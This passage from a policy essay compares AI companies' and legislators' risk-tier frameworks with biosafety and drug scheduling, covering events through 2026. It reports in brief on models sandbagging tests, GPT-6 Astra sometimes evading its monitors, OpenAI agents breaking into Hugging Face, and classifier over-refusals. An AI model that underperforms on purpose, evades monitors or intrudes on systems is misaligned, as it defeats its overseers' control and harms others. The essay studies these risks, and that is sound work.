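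In a footnote, Anthropic explained that an ASL, like a biosafety level, is strictly a set of safeguards, but that it would use "an ASL-3 model" as shorthand for a model that needs the ASL-3 safeguards. This shorthand merges the hazard with the precautions, a habit WHO had tried to end.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who stole a model could remove that training for less than 1% of what the model cost to train. Anthropic therefore judged a model by its underlying abilities, whether or not it refused to use them. NIH treated weakened strains similarly and disregarded changes that someone could reverse.

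A new model started at ASL-2 and moved up only if tests found warning signs. To make up for this lenient default, Anthropic set its tests to trigger early. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the real threshold, so a model that just missed the trigger at one test would still be 1.5-fold short of the threshold at the next. This assumes that developers can measure the margin, but a year later Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't predict the margin confidently with its methods.

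If a test triggered before the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the company decided the test was too sensitive, it would write a new one and amend the policy before resuming. The board had to approve any amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies.

Another footnote in the policy allowed a model to drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defences improved or if the dangerous information became widely available elsewhere. Anthropic would not count information available from other companies' language models, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". The policy didn't specify who would decide on such a move or what evidence they would need. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026.

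### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It scored each category before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if every such score was high or lower. WHO's manual similarly rates laboratory work before and after controls. Under both systems, better safeguards can lower the final rating without changing the underlying hazard.

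OpenAI planned to get the second score by repeating its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. It later called this approach flawed, presumably because a model can refuse every test question and still comply with a more skilled attacker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead requires a separate report on how well the safeguards work.

The 2025 revision also dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its actual work, and changed the other two. These are the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons:

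| Level | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Helps people with basic training create a known threat, or enables an expert to develop a new one | Helps people with basic training create a known threat |
| Critical | Enables anyone to create a known threat, enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without people | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |

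When OpenAI rewrote its tiers in 2025, it lowered the ratings of some hypothetical models without any new evidence about what such models could do. A model that enabled experts to develop a new but only moderately dangerous weapon would have been High in 2023 but would not necessarily be High in 2025. A model that enabled people with no training to make a known weapon would have dropped from Critical to High.

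Both versions use a pathogen list to illustrate what counts as a highly dangerous new threat. Their example is a threat comparable to a "CDC Class A biological agent", one of the agents that the CDC considers the gravest bioterrorism threats.

OpenAI also changed which dangers it tracks. A tracked risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI made nuclear and radiological threats a research topic without thresholds of their own, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. It also split up its model autonomy category, and now tracks only the part that covers an AI system's ability to speed up AI research.

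OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would handle it through other rules, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but argued that this didn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the 2023 definition of critical persuasion, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

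Zvi has the better argument about that extreme case, which OpenAI had called a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. OpenAI's position is reasonable for milder persuasion, because the harm builds slowly and people can respond. But OpenAI wrote the criteria and removed the category in the same revision, much as the DEA had done with MDMA.

A similar category, harmful manipulation, returned a year later because of legislation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The European code covers harmful manipulation, and the framework includes risk tiers for it.

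The most contested kind of downward move depends on competitors. Under the 2025 framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

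The argument for this clause is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm when criminals can use an equally capable model without them. But the least careful developer could end up setting the standard for everyone. The clause also has no step for restoring the safeguards if the competitor later improves its own, so a downgrade could be hard to reverse.

OpenAI treats test results as a lower limit on what a model can do, and starts preparing safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI will either find a test that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper limit on its ability. A model derived from one below High usually needs no extra measures unless there is reason to suspect a large gain in ability. Similarly, the classification of a microbe's strain usually starts from its parent's risk group.

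OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, with or without the group's advice. The board can reverse that decision. This process resembles the DEA's for classifying drugs, except that OpenAI has no equivalent of the health department, whose scientific findings bind the DEA.

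### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed these levels to the threats that needed the strictest controls. In April 2026 it added *tracked capability levels* for lesser dangers, including help with CBRN attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm.

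Before releasing a model at either level, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards. A critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the release is acceptably safe. Google still used both kinds of level in October 2026, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

The framework's general default is lenient. If an assessment doesn't show that a model has reached a critical level, Google treats the model's risk as acceptable. Alert thresholds are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, but Google can move a threshold if a model triggers it while still far from that level.

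For one tracked level, by contrast, uncertainty is a reason for more scrutiny, as it is for an undefined haemorrhagic fever virus. The level applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

The level for accelerating AI research has a different weakness. A model reaches it only after people have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially, though Google's alerts may give earlier warning.

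Google may also judge a release acceptable partly because competitors have already released similar models with weaker safeguards, and may lower its recommended security for the same reason. Unlike OpenAI's, Google's rules for accepting risk don't require the company to announce such a decision or stay stricter than the competitor. Google identifies the decision-maker only as "the appropriate governance function". It reviews the whole framework at least once a year but has no separate procedure for moving a model to a lower tier.

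### Thresholds in law

Legislators needed a threshold they could apply without relying on a developer's tests, and they chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

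The presumption is a conservative default, because the stricter duties apply unless the provider shows that they shouldn't. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue at the same time that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the stricter class. The Commission can also place a model that falls below the threshold in the stricter class, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

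A provider with objective, detailed and new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Act gives this right to providers of designated models and doesn't mention models covered only by the compute presumption. It also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The DEA had no deadline for cannabis petitions either, and took years to decide them.

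California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, but they write their own capability thresholds. The law does define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic and OpenAI used far higher levels of harm in their own definitions.

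New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. It also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but included a test based on spending on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it in 2026 to follow California's approach, including the $500 million revenue test. They also agreed to create a state office to oversee developers and report every year.

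A compute threshold is easy to check, and a developer can predict before training whether a model will cross it. But a more efficient training method can produce a dangerous model with less compute, so legislators have to update the threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

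### Proposals for common tiers

Some proposals would give governments much more control. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) recommends tiers "akin to the five-tier U.S. classification of drugs". The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI controls, would assign each system a tier by counting how many of three strengths it has (autonomy, generality and intelligence).

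| Tier | Trigger | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strengths | None |
| 1 | One strength | Safety audit by national authorities |
| 2 | Two strengths | Approved estimate showing that the risk of major harm is below a set limit |
| 3 | All three strengths | Certified mathematical proof that the system meets safety requirements |
| 4 | Training compute above 10^27 operations, or very fast computation in use | Prohibited unless countries agree to lift the limit |

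The count is simple, but it treats every combination of two strengths as equally dangerous. A plain average of drug harms had the same fault in 2007. Tier 3 required proofs that, according to the institute, AI systems might soon be able to produce. Without those proofs, the tier would have amounted to a ban when the institute proposed it.

The resemblance to the drug schedules is also fairly superficial. The institute's tiers have no counterpart to the schedules' criterion of accepted medical use, because they don't take into account how useful a system is. Its requirement that companies prove their products safe before release is closer to how the FDA approves medicines.

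In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of experts convened by the University of Oxford. They would base tiers on expected harm where possible, stated as the probability of a given amount of damage, because an ability alone doesn't show how likely anyone is to misuse it. Nuclear and aviation regulators already work this way. Estimates for AI are often very uncertain, and where they are too weak to use, Caputo and colleagues would use scenarios or, failing that, abilities.

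For borderline cases, they recommend a safety buffer that places uncertain models in the higher tier. The buffer would grow with measurement error and the severity of the tier, and shrinking it would require stronger evidence at higher tiers. Developers would classify a model from a forecast before training, again during and after training, and after release if the model or the threats around it changed.

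Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, because competition tempts companies to cut corners. They would eventually weigh a model's benefits too, but they think nobody can measure those benefits well enough yet.

Developers already agree on part of a common tier. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, compares the policies of six companies as of May 2025. It found that all six had a threshold for models that significantly help people with limited expertise create biological threats. But none had precisely defined "significantly" or its equivalent, and they compared models with different baselines. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI used the tools of 2021, while Amazon and Meta used whatever else was currently available.

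A model's tier can depend on the baseline it is compared with. If each new model is compared with the latest tools, every increase in danger may look small even as the total grows. Comparing models with the tools of a fixed year avoids this but becomes less realistic over time. The companies also put similar abilities in different tiers, as governments do with anthrax. Microsoft rated helping a low-skilled person make a known weapon as Critical, while OpenAI rated its closest equivalent, helping people with a basic technical background, as High.

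### What the AI tiers copied and left out

Anthropic openly borrowed from biosafety. Other similarities may have arisen independently, since anyone who designs tiers faces similar problems.

| Procedure | Older system | AI tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered levels, each adding safeguards | Biosafety levels | Anthropic's ASLs |
| Ratings before and after safeguards | WHO's 2020 manual | OpenAI (2023) and Google |
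| Regular review of the rules | Select agent list, at least every two years | OpenAI and Google, at least every year |
| A right for outsiders to propose changes | NIH's recombinant DNA rules; drug petitions | None; the EU lets providers ask for reassessment |
| Scientific advice that binds the decision-maker | Health department evaluations of drugs | None |
| An expiry date for provisional placements | Emergency drug listings | None |
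| Relief for a version shown to be less dangerous | Excluded select agent strains | No set procedure |

AI developers copied the parts of pathogen and drug classification that describe hazards and safeguards more readily than the parts that limit the decision-maker. A company can adopt numbered levels without giving up any control, but binding outside advice or a public right to petition could delay a product. Companies also have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, because publishing details of a dangerous ability might help people misuse it.

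The lack of a procedure for moving models to a lower tier probably seemed less urgent. In 2023 Anthropic believed that every leading model belonged in ASL-2, so no company had a model in a strict tier that it wanted to move. A trained model also doesn't weaken over time the way a laboratory strain of a microbe can, so the case for moving it down would usually have to come from better tests or changes in the world, such as a new vaccine.

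## 2024 to December 2026: AI tiers are applied and rewritten

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3 safeguards instead of ASL-2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed a model to stay in ASL-2 only if it was far enough below every capability threshold, and the company could no longer show that for biological weapons. It hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards.

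### The first precautionary placements

The threshold covers models that can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tests for this ability, including virus acquisition tasks. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4 found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, in ASL-2 because its gains were more modest.

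Anthropic had decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to prepare the stricter safeguards for its next top model whether or not tests showed they were needed, so they were ready when Opus 4 was. The most important were classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers and block a narrow range of help with weapons, at first only biological ones. To protect the model's weights, the company used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access. It also began to limit how fast data could leave its servers, because the weights are so large that a slow connection gives staff time to notice a theft.

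Anthropic presented the placement as provisional. It said it would keep testing Opus 4 and "may remove or adjust" the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later. In June 2025 it had announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology and described the extra testing and security it planned. In July it treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

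A strict tier protects people only if its safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. Anthropic then revised its earlier rating of that risk but still considered it low. CDC inspectors found a similar problem in 1977, when laboratories fit for class 2 work were handling class 3 viruses.

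### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI first used its highest tier, Critical, in 2026, having rated its previous models no higher than High. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

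Before it had proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training and testing.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating and gave its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

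OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The Critical rating caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident in which other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One large training run for future versions of Astra did not restart until 28 August.

At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, but OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop the model mid-task. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor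 did, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to.

A Critical rating, OpenAI's highest, doesn't prevent a model's release. Astra kept that rating, and OpenAI released it because it judged that the safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. The company's 2023 framework had set a more specific condition for release, a score of medium or lower after safeguards.

Outside evidence for the rating came three months later. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over a simulated company network without human help in every run that finished, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done this. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the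 network, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than the institute intended. But the institute had hardened the network and planted no weakness for them to find. It thinks the result supports the Critical rating, so OpenAI's precaution in August looks justified.

Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of this rating. Its four thresholds cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd to leave out cyberattacks. Hacking ability like Astra's would put a model in OpenAI's top tier but would not alone meet any of Anthropic's thresholds.

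### Has anyone lowered a precautionary placement?

Neither company appears to have done so. Anthropic reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2, but never announced doing so. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models that can help people with basic training make known weapons.

Anthropic explained part of the difficulty in February 2026, when it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run. The company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the test results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies ended.

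A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, provides the most direct evidence on whether the 2025 placements were too strict. In a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

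This is some evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI over-classified their models, since both companies' thresholds are about significant help to people with little expertise. But only nine people succeeded, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. A trial of this size could reliably detect a difference only if AI raised the completion rate from about 7% to more than 20%. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Attackers with more time to practise might get more out of the same models.

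The trial also can't show that the precaution was a mistake, because nobody had its results in May 2025. The results appeared nine months later, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. NIH could relax its rules for *E. coli* K-12 with some confidence because laboratories in 1979 were using the same bacterium that scientists had studied in 1976. But an AI developer that waits for a good trial gets results for a model that most of its customers no longer use. It could still lower that model's tier, but would gain little.

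### What the safeguards cost users

There is much less evidence about wrongly blocked work than about the models' abilities. In its 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic calls false positives inevitable but says they should affect only a narrow range of traffic. It says it had reduced them significantly since the research stage, but gives no rate. Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured the rate for a research version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points across ordinary traffic, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

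At that rate, a million requests would produce about 3,800 extra refusals. That is a small burden on the average user, but few users ask about biology, so the average can't show whether a vaccine researcher would find the model usable. If most of the extra refusals fell on people who study viruses or toxins, their rate of extra refusals could be many times higher.

Anthropic offers vetted organisations exemptions from some of the blocking and keeps monitoring how they use the model. This resembles the registration of select agent laboratories and probably has a similar weakness. An established institute can pass the vetting more easily than a student or a small company, since Anthropic requires an existing relationship and a record of following its rules.

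OpenAI warned users that Astra's checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems, and may interrupt long tasks that have no obvious connection with security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the paused action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to reduce it. It also reported that the model itself refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither statement shows how often the model and its checks together block legitimate work.

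In 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had been able to implement ASL-3 on its own and at "reasonable costs" to its operations. ASL-3 is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a strict tier is expensive, the problem Anthropic expected at higher levels.

### Changes before the first ASL-3 model

In October 2024 Anthropic turned its self-copying threshold, which had triggered ASL-3, into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would face more tests, and the company would speed up its work on safeguards, but ASL-3 would no longer apply automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger, but had come to believe that abilities at that level didn't justify ASL-3.

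The same revision made the policy's default stricter. Anthropic had previously left a model in ASL-2 unless particular tests gave a warning. Now it had to make a positive case that the model was far enough from the thresholds to stay in ASL-2. This is why Opus 4 went into ASL-3 on uncertain evidence.

Other changes loosened the company's commitments. Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical reading, points out that the 2023 policy aimed at containment, which meant preventing a model from escaping as well as from being stolen, whereas the new policy covered only security.

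Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, before training any ASL-3 model. In March 2025 it dropped that promise and committed only to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards, reasoning that dangerous abilities don't appear in neat groups. Less than two months later it released Opus 4 under ASL-3.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of abandoning the promise without clearly telling the public. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that its board had to approve changes, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the warning tests were still missing. The charge of secrecy is fairly weak, because the changelog for March 2025 records the decision. The broader complaint is stronger,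 because Anthropic made the promise so that it would know what came next before it reached ASL-3, and withdrew it shortly before it would have had to keep it.

Anthropic made the next change on 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded highly sophisticated employees working for a state from the attackers it covered. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. It argued that the danger at this level comes from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the classifiers than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights.

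That argument is a reasonable way to set priorities, but one thief could publish the weights and give everyone a model without safeguards. To guard against insiders, American officials added checks on staff who handle the most dangerous select agents. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it would keep improving its defences against sophisticated insiders, although the standard no longer required it to.

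### The February 2026 rewrite

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy named the safeguards that higher levels would require. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, keeps the ASL label for safeguards already in use but sets no fixed list of controls for future levels, because Anthropic had found such lists "overly rigid". It calls instead for a strong argument that a model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. WHO made a similar change in its 2020 laboratory manual.

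Anthropic also divided its safeguards into those it will implement regardless of what other companies do and those it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes the ASL-3 protections. The second includes security strong enough to stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic no longer promises to reach that level on its own.

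The company gave three reasons. First, its tests couldn't clearly show when a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak evidence for persuading others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the higher safeguards. RAND had judged its own fifth level "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that if it stopped to meet such requirements while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

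According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy implied that Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, and the new one removes that language. They were initially critical, and still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

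They came to a more favourable view for several reasons. Anthropic hadn't reduced any safeguard already in place. The old promise to pause had never been unconditional, because it contained an exception for cases where competitors moved ahead without similar protections. They also thought Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused. And the old policy had discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards.

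In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it grades itself against. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. These changes give outsiders more to criticise, but Anthropic still writes the goals, judges its own risks first and chooses what to redact, although the Trust must approve any outside reviewer.

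### The moving threshold for automated research

Anthropic has redefined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research more often than its other thresholds. The danger is that models could improve faster than anyone can test them, and so reach the other thresholds with little warning.

| Date | How Anthropic defined the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
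| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | One level: compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Clarified: the rate of progress in AI's overall abilities must double, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Clarified: not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI |

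Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. If better methods and more computing together increase effective compute ninefold in a normal year, then a year at double the rate has to match two normal years, with an 81-fold increase (nine times nine). Doubling the number of researchers, or the speed at which they work, might not achieve that.

Under the July 2026 wording, Anthropic must "observe or expect" this doubling. The new rate must be twice both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. Alternatively, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

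On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but it acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished the capability level defined by that ability. Under the old policy, once a model reached that level, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for each model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6, so it kept much of the analysis after dropping the threshold that would have required it.

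### METR's reviews and the November announcement

Outside reviewers disagreed with Anthropic about how close it was. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of the company's first Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that a survey of how people used the models had a small sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

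In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not yet reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The public version stated that AI was speeding up progress, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public version did not disclose how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

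METR published two assessments on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data about Anthropic's models, computing and staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

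The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the test scores, and it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Readers also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and publish its overall conclusions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, went further. She read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

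Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which required it to disclose risks to investors. On 2 November it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Eight days later, in a second amendment, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than anything it had observed in current models. The day before that announcement, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment was about a single model and the announcement was about where the company's research is heading.

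Anthropic applied the rule conservatively in the announcement, since it didn't wait to measure a doubling. The announcement also means that the threshold no longer sorts individual models as ASL-3 did, because Anthropic can cross it as a company while every model it has tested remains below it.

### Did Anthropic loosen its commitments as they came to bind?

Critics can point to the timing of Anthropic's changes. The company withdrew its promise to define ASL-4 less than two months before releasing a model under ASL-3, narrowed the security standard eight days before applying it, and abolished a research threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that a model had crossed it. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, but wants a much higher bar for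 changes a company makes when it is about to cross a line. Committing in advance was meant to stop a company from persuading itself, under pressure to release a model, that the rule shouldn't apply.

Anthropic's answer is that it wrote the early rules before anyone understood the abilities they described. That is plausible for the self-copying tests, which it had called provisional from the start. NIH also had to revise rules it wrote for a hazard nobody had observed. Some changes went in the other direction, such as the burden of proof that put Opus 4 in ASL-3. Mowshowitz himself thinks Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions so far about which models to release. He expects them to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't.

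The dates alone don't show which explanation is right, because a company learns most about a threshold as its models get close to it. The best evidence is what happened to the safeguards. Anthropic kept ASL-3, which it could manage, and stopped promising the higher security that it couldn't be sure of achieving alone. When it announced in November that it had met the research threshold, its recommendation for the industry at that threshold was security against the strongest state attackers. Anthropic itself planned to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse its critical development work, and submit its Risk Reports to outside review. Williams and Freund had written that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting it had crossed a threshold. The new policy made this easier to admit, and Anthropic's announcement came nine months after the change.

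## When a cautious starting tier is worth its cost for AI models

Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards before it had proof that the model needed them, and OpenAI did the same with Astra. Such caution can be worthwhile even when a model is probably safe, depending on how bad it would be to place the model in too strict or too lenient a tier, and how long it would stay in the stricter one.

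### Weighing the two errors

Let p be the probability that a model belongs in the stricter tier. Let C_o be the total harm from over-classification, such as blocked research and lost business. Let C_u be the harm from under-classification that the stricter safeguards would have prevented.

The stricter tier is a mistake only if the model didn't need it, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_o. The lenient tier is a mistake only if the model did need stricter safeguards, so its expected cost is p × C_u. The stricter tier is therefore the better choice when

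p > C_o / (C_o + C_u)

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that over-classification costs 1 for every year it lasts and under-classification causes a one-off loss of 50.

| Length of the strict placement | C_o | Stricter tier is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1% |
| 1 year | 1 | 2% |
| 5 years | 5 | 9% |
| 20 years | 20 | 29% |
| 50 years | 50 | 50% |

A placement that is sensible for a year can be wasteful if it lasts fifty. The health department's 1970 letter on cannabis recommended a temporary placement, until certain studies were finished, but Congress enacted something closer to a long-term one.

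How long a placement lasts depends partly on whether the tier blocks the evidence needed to leave it. If a strict tier allows research, and each year brings a 50% chance of settling whether an item belongs there, an unnecessary placement lasts two years on average and the break-even probability is about 4%. If the tier's rules obstruct research and cut that yearly chance to 5%, the average rises to twenty years and the break-even probability to 29%, even though the item is just as dangerous. Anyone choosing a default tier therefore needs to know how an item could leave it, as well as how dangerous the item might be.

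The formula also assumes that the stricter safeguards prevent all the harm. If they prevent only half, C_u falls to 25 and the one-year break-even roughly doubles, to 4%.

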